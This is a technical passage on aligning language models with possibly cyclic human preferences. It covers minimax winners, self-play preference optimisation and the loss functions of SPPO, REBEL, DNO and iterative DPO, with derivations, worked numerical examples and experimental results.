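How often cycles occur depends on how much raters disagree. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle. If three or more raters each rank $n$ responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. Real raters do not rank at random, since nearly everyone prefers a competent answer to gibberish. A cycle among hundreds of responses may also involve only bad ones that a trained policy would never give. The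 theorem makes a perfect reward function unlikely for a large set of responses, but it does not measure how much harm an imperfect one does.

Replacing the raters with a single AI supervisor does not remove the problem. Swamy notes in his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), that language models acting as judges often have cyclic preferences too.

### The minimax winner

In the preference game, two players each choose a policy for the same prompt. We sample one response from each policy and ask the supervisor which is better. The first player's payoff is the probability of winning:

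$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The second player receives the remainder, $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A minimax winner is a policy with the best possible worst case:

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the three-group example, if a policy always gives response A, it loses to C two-thirds of the time. A policy that always gives B, or always gives C, loses to one of the other responses just as often. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly half its contests against any opponent, so it is the minimax winner.

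Such a policy always exists. For a finite set of responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a value $v$ such that the first player can secure at least $v$ and the second can hold the first to at most $v$, thereby securing at least $1-v$. Both players have the same options and face the same supervisor, so they can secure the same amount. Hence $v = 1 - v$, which gives $v = 1/2$. The theorem requires that players can randomise, which policies already do.

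The minimax winner is sometimes a policy that always gives the same response. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, this happens exactly when a majority prefers one response to each of the others, and that the minimax winner is then unique. The other responses may still form a cycle among themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats all the others, so the minimax winner also maximises reward, provided that neither method includes a KL penalty.

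The minimax winner does not always protect minorities. If A and B are the only responses and 51 per cent of raters prefer A, the minimax winner never gives B. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models because, when raters are evenly split, a tiny estimation error can tip the policy entirely to one side. The minimax winner is just as sensitive here, because every mixture of A and B is a minimax winner at exactly 50 per cent, but only "always A" is at 51 per cent.

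Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that an outright winner is rare when there are many responses. With three raters and $n$ responses, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their proof allows responses to differ in quality by giving each a weight, and those with larger weights are more likely to rank highly. However, the upper bound on the probability includes a factor of $(2r)^6$, where $r$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If the best response has ten times the weight of the worst, this factor is 64 million, and the bound is uninformative until $n$ is extremely large.

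### What a reward model chooses instead

We can still fit the Bradley-Terry model to preferences that it cannot represent. Suppose both responses in each pair come independently from a sampling distribution $\mu$. Setting the gradient of the reward-model loss to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

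The left side rises with $r(y)$, so the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate against $\mu$. If $\mu$ is uniform, the top-ranked response is what social choice theorists call the Borda winner. The SPO paper called it the Copeland winner, which is the option that beats the most other options, and Swamy corrects this in his thesis.

The response with the highest average win rate can lose to another response head to head. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the minimax winner. A loses to C by the same margin but beats B by five votes to none, so its average win rate against its rivals is 70 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for C. A reward fitted to these preferences therefore ranks A first, even though the preferences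 contain no cycle.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for cyclic preferences, showing that in some cases neither reward-based RLHF nor DPO finds the minimax winner at any value of the KL coefficient $\beta$. Their example has three responses, X, Y and Z, and a reference policy that gives each equally often. The supervisor prefers X to Y 70 per cent of the time, always prefers Y to Z, and always prefers Z to X. The minimax winner gives X and Y each $5/12$ of the time and Z $1/6$ of the time.

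If the dataset covers each pair equally, the average win rates against the other two responses are 35 per cent for X, 65 per cent for Y and 50 per cent for Z. An exact Bradley-Terry fit gives rewards of about $-0.42$ for X, $0.42$ for Y and $0$ for Z. For any $\beta$, the optimal policy produces Y most often and X least often, while the minimax winner gives X and Y equal shares. Swamy and colleagues simplify the rewards in their proof to 1 for Y and 0 for the others, which leads to the same conclusion.

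This result concerns a single fit to a fixed set of pairs. If the pairs come from the current policy, then $\mu = \pi_t$, and the fitted reward ranks responses by $r_t(y)$, the win rate used in the multiplicative-weights update. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest that standard RLHF or DPO may find minimax winners on average if developers collect fresh pairs and refit often enough.

### From two players to one

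Game theorists have long known that two no-regret algorithms can solve such a game by playing each other. In round $t$ the players choose policies $p_t$ and $q_t$, and each player's loss is its probability of losing. The first player's loss would have been $P(q_t \succ p)$ if it had chosen $p$ instead, and the second's would have been $P(p_t \succ q)$ if it had chosen $q$. Exactly one of them wins each contest, so their actual losses add to 1.

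Let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the averages of the policies over $T$ rounds. Payoffs are linear in each policy's probabilities, so facing every $q_t$ in turn is the same, on average, as facing $\bar q$. Adding the two players' regrets and dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_1(T) + \mathrm{Reg}_2(T)}{T} = 1 - \min_p P(\bar q \succ p) - \min_q P(\bar p \succ q)$$

Because $1 - P(\bar q \succ p) = P(p \succ \bar q)$, the right side equals

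$$\max_p P(p \succ \bar q) - \min_q P(\bar p \succ q)$$

This is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply to the other's average policy. If both algorithms have no regret, this total tends to zero, so the average policies approach an equilibrium. For language models, this approach, called duelling, would mean keeping two policies in memory and training each against an opponent that keeps changing, which is often unstable.

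Swamy and colleagues remove the second player by induction. Suppose both players start from the same policy and use the same algorithm. In any round where $p_t = q_t$, the losses $P(q_t \succ \cdot)$ and $P(p_t \succ \cdot)$ are the same function. Since both players have received the same losses so far, the algorithm gives them the same next policy, so $p_{t+1} = q_{t+1}$. If the algorithm is randomised, the players can share the random numbers. The second player is therefore always a copy of the first, and there is no need to run it.

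With one player, the two regrets are equal and $\bar q = \bar p$. The possible gain from switching is then $2\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, which is why Swamy and colleagues call $\bar p$ a $2\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$-approximate minimax winner. By symmetry each side accounts for half of it, so

$$\min_q P(\bar p \succ q) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

For example, if the regret per round is 0.02, the supervisor prefers the average policy to any opponent at least 48 per cent of the time.

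The proof works for any no-regret algorithm, but only if each comparison produces a single number. Swamy points out that the proof does not extend directly to supervisors that judge responses on several criteria, because the minimax theorem fails when payoffs are lists of numbers. He and his co-authors used the theory of Blackwell approachability to derive a single-player method for that case.

DAgger can return the best single policy from all its rounds, but this doesn't work in self-play. Every policy beats itself exactly half the time, so the loss is the same in every round and can't be used to choose a good policy. Each policy can have a weakness that some opponent exploits, even when the average of all the policies has almost none. To use the average, we would have to keep the policies from every round and pick one at random for each response.

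### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative-weights update is one algorithm that the theorem allows, and in self-play its regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. The update multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r_t(y)}$ and then divides by $Z_t$, the sum of the results. Take logarithms and add up the changes over $T$ rounds:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{T+1}(y)}{\pi_1(y)} = \eta \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(y) - \sum_{t=1}^T \log Z_t$$

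The left side is at most $\log(1/\pi_1(y))$, because no probability exceeds 1. To bound $Z_t$, note that the win rates lie between 0 and 1, and that their average under $\pi_t$ is exactly $1/2$. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, then gives $\log Z_t \le \eta/2 + \eta^2/8$. Substituting both bounds and dividing by $\eta T$, we get

$$P(y \succ \bar\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\log(1/\pi_1(y))}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

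No response beats the average policy by more than the sum of the last two terms. The first term comes from starting with too little probability on $y$, and it shrinks as the rounds accumulate. The second comes from taking large steps. With three responses, a uniform start and 1,000 rounds, the best step size is about 0.094, and the two terms add up to about 0.023.

If an opponent $q$ mixes many responses, the KL divergence of $q$ from the starting policy replaces $\log(1/\pi_1(y))$, so the guarantee is strongest against opponents that resemble the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 samples, and the opponent always gives that kind but otherwise writes as the starting policy would. The divergence is then $\log 10{,}000$, about 9.2, and about 1,850 idealised rounds reduce the possible shortfall to 0.05.

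Convergence is faster if one response is clearly best. Swamy and colleagues suppose that this response beats each of the others by some margin $\Delta$, and that the margin between any two of the others is no larger. The error of the average policy then shrinks in proportion to $n \log T/(\Delta T)$ for $n$ responses, instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. For example, if there are only two responses and the supervisor prefers the first 80 per cent of the time, the first response's win rate against any policy is 0.3 higher than the second's. With $\eta = 1$, each update multiplies the first response's odds by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. After 20 updates the odds are about 400 to 1, so the policy almost always chooses the first response. The policy's total regret never exceeds about 0.77, so after 1,000 rounds the average policy's shortfall is below 0.001.

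This faster rate suggests that we lose little by using SPO when a reward function would have been adequate. But the bound includes a factor of $n$, and language models have far too many possible responses for the bound to be useful.

### A cycle of three, round by round

Suppose that the supervisor prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.7, and C to A with probability 0.6. In a cycle of three, each response's probability in the minimax winner is proportional to how far the preference probability between the other two is from one half. This margin is 0.2 for B against C, 0.1 for C against A, and 0.3 for A against B, so the minimax winner is the distribution $(1/3, 1/6, 1/2)$ over A, B and C.

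We can check this by computing the winner's score against each response. Against A, it scores $\tfrac13(0.5) + \tfrac16(0.2) + \tfrac12(0.6) = 0.5$, and it also scores 0.5 against B and C. C gets the largest share because only C beats A, whose win over B is the most decisive of the three.

With equal starting probabilities, A's win rate is $(0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3$, or about 0.567, and B's and C's are both about 0.467. With $\eta = 2$, the first update gives $(0.379, 0.310, 0.310)$. Against this policy, the win rates are about 0.562, 0.448 and 0.476, and the second update gives $(0.427, 0.279, 0.294)$. C should end up with half the probability, but its share has fallen from 0.333 to 0.294.

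C loses ground because B, which usually beats it, is still common. As A grows, B becomes rarer, and C begins to profit from beating A. Continuing with the same step size gives the following probabilities:

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 13 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
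| Minimax winner | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

C overtakes A after 13 updates and then overshoots its target. B starts to recover once C is common enough, and the cycle repeats. The policy circles the minimax winner without settling on it, so the guarantee applies to the average policy. Making the final policy converge requires a different update or a modified game.

Averaging works because the policy moves in circles. If it returns to its starting point after a full turn, the relative probabilities of the three responses are unchanged, so all three must have had the same total win rate over that turn. All three then do equally well against the average policy, and only the minimax winner has that property. With $\eta = 2$ the circles widen noticeably on each turn, and the term $\eta/8$ alone allows a shortfall of 0.25. Smaller steps keep the policy's path closer to a closed loop.

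Fitting a reward model to the same number of comparisons for each pair leads to a different policy. A has the highest average win rate, and B and C tie for second. A's fitted reward is about 0.41 higher than theirs, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy gives A about 97 per cent of the time. If an opponent always gives C, the supervisor would prefer the opponent's response to this policy's about 59 per cent of the time.

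### Responses made of many steps

Since there are too many possible responses to update one by one, Swamy and colleagues also analyse a version for tasks with $H$ steps and $|A|$ possible actions at each. This version runs a separate multiplicative-weights update for every partial sequence. An action's score is the policy's expected final win rate if it takes that action and then continues as usual.

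A standard lemma splits the total regret into a sum over the $H$ steps, and the regret at each step is at most $4\sqrt{T \log |A|}$. Applying the one-player theorem, Swamy and colleagues find that the average policy is an approximate minimax winner with an error of at most

$$8H\sqrt{\frac{\log |A|}{T}}$$

This error is on a payoff scale from $-1$ to 1. The supervisor therefore prefers the average policy to any opponent with probability at least $1/2 - 2H\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$. For responses of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this bound requires about 184 million rounds to bring the shortfall from $1/2$ below 0.05. If we treat the entire response as one action and use the earlier bound, about 230,000 rounds are enough, but each round would update $10^{500}$ probabilities.

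These figures apply to lookup tables. A neural network applies what it learns from one partial response to similar ones, so it can improve in far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The bounds also assume that the algorithm knows every response's exact win rate in each round, but in practice it sees only a few labels. Swamy and colleagues show that, for a finite set of options, single comparisons are enough if the algorithm gives more weight to results for options it was unlikely to sample. The error still shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but it grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of options.

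### SPO as a training method

In each round, the practical version of SPO proceeds as follows:

1. Let the current policy attempt the task.
2. Compare the attempt with each one in a queue of recent attempts, and record the fraction of comparisons it wins.
3. Divide this win rate equally among the steps of the attempt and treat the shares as rewards.
4. Pass the rewards to a standard algorithm such as PPO, which updates the policy.
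5. Add the attempt to the queue and remove the oldest one.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data rather than the average that the theorem describes. Dividing the reward equally does not change which policies are optimal, because the shares add up to the original win rate, but Swamy and colleagues found that it made learning much faster.

In the experiments, the queue held between 10 and 1,000 attempts. The queue works only if all the attempts are at the same task. Language models receive many different prompts, and comparing answers to different prompts is pointless, so Swamy and colleagues propose sampling at least two responses to each prompt and scoring each one against the others.

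Later methods replace the reinforcement learning in step 4 with a supervised step.

### Tests in simulated control

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. Their baseline used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy networks, but took its rewards from a Bradley-Terry reward model. They kept updating this reward model on new comparisons during training, which makes the baseline stronger than two-stage RLHF, which freezes the reward model.

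The first test used three options and three groups of raters whose pooled preferences formed a cycle. Across many group sizes, SPO's average choices over 50 million steps matched the minimax winner almost exactly. The reward-model baseline usually ended up choosing a single option. Refitting the reward model more often might in theory have fixed this, but when Swamy and colleagues tried it, training became unstable.

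In a second cyclic test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a flat surface. The simulated supervisor mostly judged the robot's final direction from the centre, and an end position lost to any other in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it. It also favoured distance from the centre, up to a radius of 10. Every direction loses to another, so the minimax winner should spread over all directions. As training progressed, SPO's robot moved in circles of roughly that radius. Its policy at any moment favoured a particular direction, and only the average over training covered them all, much as in the three-response example.

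When the preferences came from an ordinary reward function, SPO learned at least as quickly as the baseline. This setting was expected to suit the baseline best, because its reward model could in principle identify which steps led to the reward. SPO used about 1 million comparisons in these runs and the baseline about 2.5 million, although Swamy and colleagues did not try to minimise the number for either method.

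SPO did worse when Swamy and colleagues took the same reward-based preferences and reversed each label with a fixed probability. It roughly matched the baseline on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. They attribute this to averaging, because a reward model is fitted to many comparisons and individual errors partly cancel, whereas SPO passes each noisy win rate straight to the learner. They suggest that a learned preference model could restore the averaging without requiring a single reward. Human labels are noisy, so this weakness matters for language models, at least if the labels are used directly in training.

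The last test used preferences that depend on the whole history of an attempt. The robot had to collect as much reward as possible, but no more than a set limit during the final quarter. A robot that behaves the same way throughout can earn at most four times that limit, so a higher total shows that it learned to slow down near the end. SPO consistently exceeded that total, and the baseline often failed to reach it.

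The baseline was at a disadvantage here because its reward model scored each step separately and added up the scores, and no such sum can express a limit on the final quarter alone. Swamy notes in his thesis that reward models for language models usually base their score on the prompt and the complete response. Such models can represent this kind of preference, so SPO's advantage in this test may not carry over to text. Its advantage on cyclic preferences does not depend on whether the reward model scores single steps or whole responses, because no fixed reward can reproduce a cycle.

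## The supervised step: fitting the policy to its target

Swamy and colleagues' theorem assumes that each round ends with exactly the policy that the multiplicative-weights update prescribes. We cannot set a language model to that policy directly, because the model's probabilities all come from one shared set of parameters. The developer can only train it towards that policy on a limited sample of responses. SPPO, REBEL and DNO use different loss functions to do this, but all aim at the same next policy. Iterative DPO looks very similar in code, but a different policy usually minimises its loss.

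### The target and its normaliser

For a single prompt, the exact next policy is

$$\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta r_t(y)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y} \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta r_t(y)}$$

Taking logarithms gives an equation that every response has to satisfy:

$$\log \frac{\tilde\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\, r_t(y) - \log Z_t$$

The change in log-probability on the left is easy to compute, and comparing $y$ with a few fresh samples gives an estimate of its win rate $r_t(y)$. The normaliser $Z_t$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response.

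$Z_t$ is also the average of $e^{\eta r_t(y)}$ over the policy's own responses, so sampling could estimate it, but this would require many more comparisons. The estimate is poor when $\eta$ is large, because a few rare responses can dominate the average. With $\eta = 10$, a response with a win rate of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one with a win rate of 0.5.

Reinforcement learning avoids computing the normaliser $Z_t$ by maximising the expected win rate minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_t$, an objective in which $Z_t$ is only a constant. But the expectation is over the policy in training, so the developer needs new samples as that policy changes. Rosset and colleagues add that ignoring the normaliser can make the gradient estimates noisy. The usual remedy is to estimate a baseline too, but then the policy, the baseline and the win rates all change at once.

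The supervised methods fit the policy to the logarithmic equation. The exact next policy has zero error on any set of responses, whichever model generated them. The choice of responses affects only how much data a good fit requires.

### SPPO: one response at a time

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit each response separately. Their method, SPPO, has almost the same name as SPO, but they developed it independently and for language models from the start. Each round has four steps:

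1. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have the supervisor compare them with one another, and average each response's results into an estimated win rate $\hat r_t(y)$.
3. Choose which of the responses to keep for training.
4. Fit the next policy by minimising the average of

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(\hat r_t(y) - \tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

The constant $\eta/2$ replaces $\log Z_t$. A response that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same, while better responses should gain probability and worse ones should lose it.

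Wu and colleagues motivate the constant with a supervisor whose verdict on each pair is an independent fair coin toss. Given enough samples, every response then wins half the time and $\log Z_t$ is exactly $\eta/2$. For other supervisors, $\log Z_t$ is at least $\eta/2$ because the average win rate is $1/2$ and the exponential function is convex. By Hoeffding's lemma, it is at most $\eta^2/8$ higher. With $\eta = 0.1$ the error is at most about 0.001, negligible next to targets of up to 0.05.

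The error matters when steps are large. In the earlier example, two equally likely responses have win rates of 0.75 and 0.25. With $\eta = 10$, their SPPO targets are 2.5 and $-2.5$. But a response that starts at 50 per cent can gain at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, in log-probability, so no policy can meet both targets. The best compromise gives the first response about 96 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent under the exact update, so the approximation makes the step smaller in this example.

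Each target applies to a whole response. For a response of 500 tokens, a target of 2 means an average rise of 0.004 in each token's log-probability, which raises its probability by less than half a per cent. The loss does not specify how to divide the change among the tokens.

Wu and colleagues prove the multiplicative-weights guarantee for SPPO's average policy, with $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Their proof uses the true normaliser and assumes that the model can represent each target exactly. The constant $\eta/2$ becomes accurate as $\eta$ shrinks.

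### REBEL and DNO: fitting differences

If we subtract one response's equation from another's, the normaliser cancels, as it did in the derivation of DPO. What remains on the left is the log-ratio gap, the difference in how much the two log-probabilities have changed since the previous round:

$$g(y, y') = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}$$

For the exact next policy, $g(y,y') = \eta\,\big(r_t(y) - r_t(y')\big)$.

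In *REBEL* (2024), Gao, Chang and colleagues fit this by least squares. The loss for a pair is

$$\left(\frac{g(y,y')}{\eta} - \big(r_t(y) - r_t(y')\big)\right)^2$$

They present it mainly for a fixed reward function, and extend it to cyclic preferences by using win rates as rewards. If the loss is zero for every pair, then $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)) - \eta r_t(y)$ has the same value for every response. Because probabilities sum to one, this value must be $-\log Z_t$, so the fitted policy is the multiplicative-weights target.

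Gao and colleagues show that taking a single step of the Gauss-Newton method, a standard way of solving least-squares problems, turns REBEL into the natural policy gradient, a classical reinforcement learning algorithm. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the policy's outputs change, rather than its parameters, but it requires operations on a matrix that is impractically large for a language model. REBEL uses ordinary gradient descent instead.

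Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, fits the same gap with a cross-entropy loss. It first turns the difference in win rates into a soft label, a number between 0 and 1:

$$z = \sigma\big(r_t(y) - r_t(y')\big)$$

The loss is then

$$-z \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{g(y,y')}{\eta}\right) - (1-z) \log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{g(y,y')}{\eta}\right)$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the label, so at the minimum $g = \eta\,(r_t(y) - r_t(y'))$, as in REBEL. Win rates differ by at most 1, which keeps $z$ between 0.27 and 0.73. However, $z$ is not the probability that the supervisor prefers $y$ to $y'$. Even if $y$ wins every direct comparison with $y'$, $z$ can be close to 0.5 because the overall win rate of $y$ may be only slightly higher.

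Close to the minimum, the DNO loss behaves like the REBEL loss multiplied by about one-eighth. Further away, the DNO loss grows in proportion to the error, while REBEL's squared loss grows with the square of the error, so a pair that the policy gets badly wrong has less influence in DNO than in REBEL. With exact win rates and a flexible enough model, both losses lead to the same policy.

### Iterative DPO: hard labels and a moving reference

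Iterative DPO needs only a preference label for each pair, not win rates. Because the reference policy resets to $\pi_t$ every round, the DPO loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\beta\, g(y_w, y_l))$, with the same gap $g$ as in REBEL and DNO.

Where this loss has its minimum depends on how often the supervisor labels the pair. Over many labels, a fraction $P(y \succ y')$ of them favour $y$, and the average loss is lowest at

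$$g(y,y') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P(y \succ y')}{1 - P(y \succ y')}$$

If the supervisor labels the pair only once, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it.

### One pair through four losses

Suppose two responses have win rates of 0.7 and 0.4 against the current policy, and the supervisor prefers the first to the second 80 per cent of the time. If $\eta = 10$, the matching DPO setting is $\beta = 0.1$, since both multiply the score in the exponent by 10.

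| Method | What the loss uses | Change in log-probability at the minimum | Log-ratio gap | Relative odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Each win rate minus 0.5 | $+2$ and $-1$ | 3 | 20 |
| REBEL | Win-rate difference, 0.3 | Only the gap is fixed | 3 | 20 |
| DNO | Soft label $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$ | Only the gap is fixed | 3 | 20 |
| Iterative DPO, many labels | Head-to-head probability, 0.8 | Only the gap is fixed | 13.9 | About 1 million |
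| Iterative DPO, one label | "First preferred" | Only the gap is fixed | No limit | No limit |

Fitting each response to its own target guards against displacement, where both responses in a pair lose probability. If the first response's log-probability falls by 5 and the second's by 8, the gap is 3, which is a perfect fit under REBEL and DNO. Under SPPO, the errors are $-7$ and $-7$, for a total squared loss of 98. Wu and colleagues consider separate targets especially important when each prompt has only one pair. With several responses to a prompt, the pairwise losses link more of the probabilities, which leaves less room for the whole set to drift downwards.

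### Over-confident updates

If the two responses start out equally likely, a gap of 3 leaves the second with about 5 per cent of their combined probability, while a gap of 13.9 leaves it with about one part in a million. One round of iterative DPO therefore turns a clear but far from unanimous preference into near-certainty.

The cause is that the two methods measure preference on different scales. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so with $\eta = 10$ no gap can exceed 10. The DPO loss uses log-odds, which have no upper limit. With $\beta = 0.1$, a head-to-head probability of 0.99 gives a gap of 46, and 0.999 gives 69. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.46 would reduce the gap for the earlier pair to 3, but other pairs would need other values, and for a pair with only one label, no finite gap minimises the loss at any $\beta$.

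A single label is also wrong, meaning that it goes against the majority, 20 per cent of the time in this example, and the loss then pushes just as hard in the opposite direction. Training on many similar pairs lets these errors partly cancel, because the model's parameters are shared. But the averaging moves the gap towards 13.9, not 3.

In practice, the step is limited because training stops early. When the gap reaches 3, where REBEL and DNO would stop, the DPO gradient for a correctly ordered pair still has 85 per cent of its initial weight. The length of the round and the learning rate therefore help determine how far the policy moves. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version of DNO with a DPO loss and found that a tenfold change in learning rate shifted benchmark win rates by 5 to 10 points.

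The losses differ much less at the start of a round. At the first gradient step, every log-ratio is zero. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from $\pi_t$, the average DPO gradient then points in the direction that most quickly raises the policy's win rate against $\pi_t$, because averaging the labels gives $P(y \succ y')$ and averaging over the second response gives $r_t(y)$. The SPPO and REBEL gradients point in the same direction, and the DNO gradient very nearly does. SPPO's approximate normaliser does not change this first step on average. Wu and colleagues therefore describe SPPO as a semi-online policy gradient method, which refreshes its samples once a round instead of at every step.

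This gives some support to Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary DPO could find minimax winners if developers refreshed the pairs often enough. Over-confidence builds up within a round as the policy moves away from the point where the gradients agree, so short rounds leave less time for it to grow.

One experiment by Gao and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the loss. They used REBEL to train models to summarise forum posts, then replaced its squared loss with the DPO loss and each reward difference with a label for the better response. With GPT-4 as the judge, the REBEL model's summaries beat human-written ones 70.2 per cent of the time at 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 63.1 per cent for the iterative DPO model. At 1.4 billion, the figures were 55.1 and 47.2 per cent, and results varied by about 1.4 points between training runs. Both 2.8-billion models ended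 up at a similar KL divergence from the starting model, 29.0 for REBEL and 28.1 for iterative DPO, so staying closer to the starting model does not explain REBEL's better results. A more likely explanation is that the size of each reward difference contained information that the labels discarded.

The weakness of bounded targets is noise. If the supervisor gives one win-or-loss verdict on a response against each of five opponents, and the response's true win rate is 0.7, the estimated win rate has a standard error of about 0.2. With $\eta = 10$, the SPPO target then has an error of about 2, as large as the target itself. A supervisor that reports probabilities, more samples or a smaller $\eta$ reduces the error.

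### Each exact update beats the previous policy

The multiplicative-weights guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, which practitioners generally don't want to deploy. Rosset and colleagues point to a second property of the exact update that applies to individual rounds.

The average of $r_t(y)$ over the responses of a policy $\pi$ is the probability $P(\pi \succ \pi_t)$ that the supervisor prefers $\pi$ to the current policy. We can therefore reuse the derivation of DPO's optimal policy, with $r_t$ as the reward, $\pi_t$ as the reference and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. It shows that $\tilde\pi_{t+1}$ maximises

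$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\eta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

The current policy itself scores exactly $1/2$ on this objective, since it ties with itself and its divergence from itself is zero. The maximum cannot be lower, so

$$P(\tilde\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \frac12 + \frac{1}{\eta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

The supervisor prefers the new policy to the old one more than half the time, unless the policy has stopped changing. The inequality is also rather conservative. Averaging the logarithmic equation over $\tilde\pi_{t+1}$, then over $\pi_t$, and subtracting the second result from the first gives the exact margin, which is $1/\eta$ times the sum of the divergences between the two policies in both directions.

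In the example of two equally likely responses, an update with $\eta = 1$ produces a divergence of 0.030. The inequality therefore guarantees a win rate of at least 0.530 against the previous policy, and the actual win rate is 0.561.

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but when preferences are cyclic, a policy can beat its predecessor at every step and still end up losing to the policy it started from. In the three-response cycle of the previous section, every update beats the previous policy, but after 20 updates A's share has fallen to about 22 per cent, and the supervisor prefers the starting policy to the current one about 51 per cent of the time. The inequality also covers only the supervisor and prompts used in training. As Tsai and colleagues note, it does not imply that benchmark scores rise each round or that the policy overtakes a fixed teacher.

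### How many pairs a good fit needs

These properties belong to the exact update, so we need to know how close the fitted policy $\pi_{t+1}$ comes to it. Rosset and colleagues measure the distance by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of responses. With $N$ training pairs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, their theorem gives

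$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{t+1}, \tilde\pi_{t+1}\big)^2\right] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{C_t\, R^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

The set $\Pi$ of candidate policies must contain the exact target, and $R$ bounds the rewards these policies imply.

The coverage factor $C_t$ is the ratio of two averages of the squared error in the fitted policy's log-ratio gaps. The numerator averages over pairs with one response from the exact target and one from the fitted policy, and the denominator averages over the training pairs. $C_t$ is large if the fit is worst on responses that these two policies often produce but the training data rarely contain.

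Suppose the fitted policy is wrong only about one kind of response, which makes up 1 per cent of the training responses and about 20 per cent of the output of both new policies. The error shows up in a pair only if exactly one of its two responses is of this kind. This holds for about 32 per cent of pairs from the new policies and 2 per cent of the training pairs, so $C_t$ is about 16, and the fit needs about 16 times as much data as it would with perfect coverage. Sampling from the current policy tends to keep $C_t$ moderate as long as one round does not change the policy too much.

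### From fitting errors to the self-play guarantee

Rosset and colleagues say that they expect the fitting errors to add to Swamy and colleagues' bound, without proving it. Gao and colleagues do prove such a result, for a fixed reward. If the average REBEL loss on fresh pairs is at most $\varepsilon$ in every round, then with a suitable step size at least one of the $T$ learned policies falls short of any comparison policy's expected reward by no more than

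$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac1T} + \sqrt{C\varepsilon}\right)$$

Each pair has one response from the current policy and one from a base distribution $\mu$. The coverage factor $C$ here is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under $\mu$. The fit has to be good on average over such pairs, but not necessarily for every response.

The same reasoning works for self-play if we repeat the multiplicative-weights proof and keep track of the errors. In round $t$, write the fitted policy as

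$$\frac1\eta \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = r_t(y) + e_t(y) - c_t$$

where $e_t(y)$ is the error in the win rate that the policy has in effect learned, and the constant $c_t$ makes the average error under $\pi_t$ zero. Summing over the rounds and averaging over an opponent $q$ gives the earlier bound with two changes. The normaliser now contains the errors, which slightly enlarges the term for the step size, and the opponent's average error appears as an extra term. That average is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is now the largest ratio of $q$ to $\mu$. The result is

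$$P(q \succ \bar\pi) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_1)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta (1+w)^2}{8} + \sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

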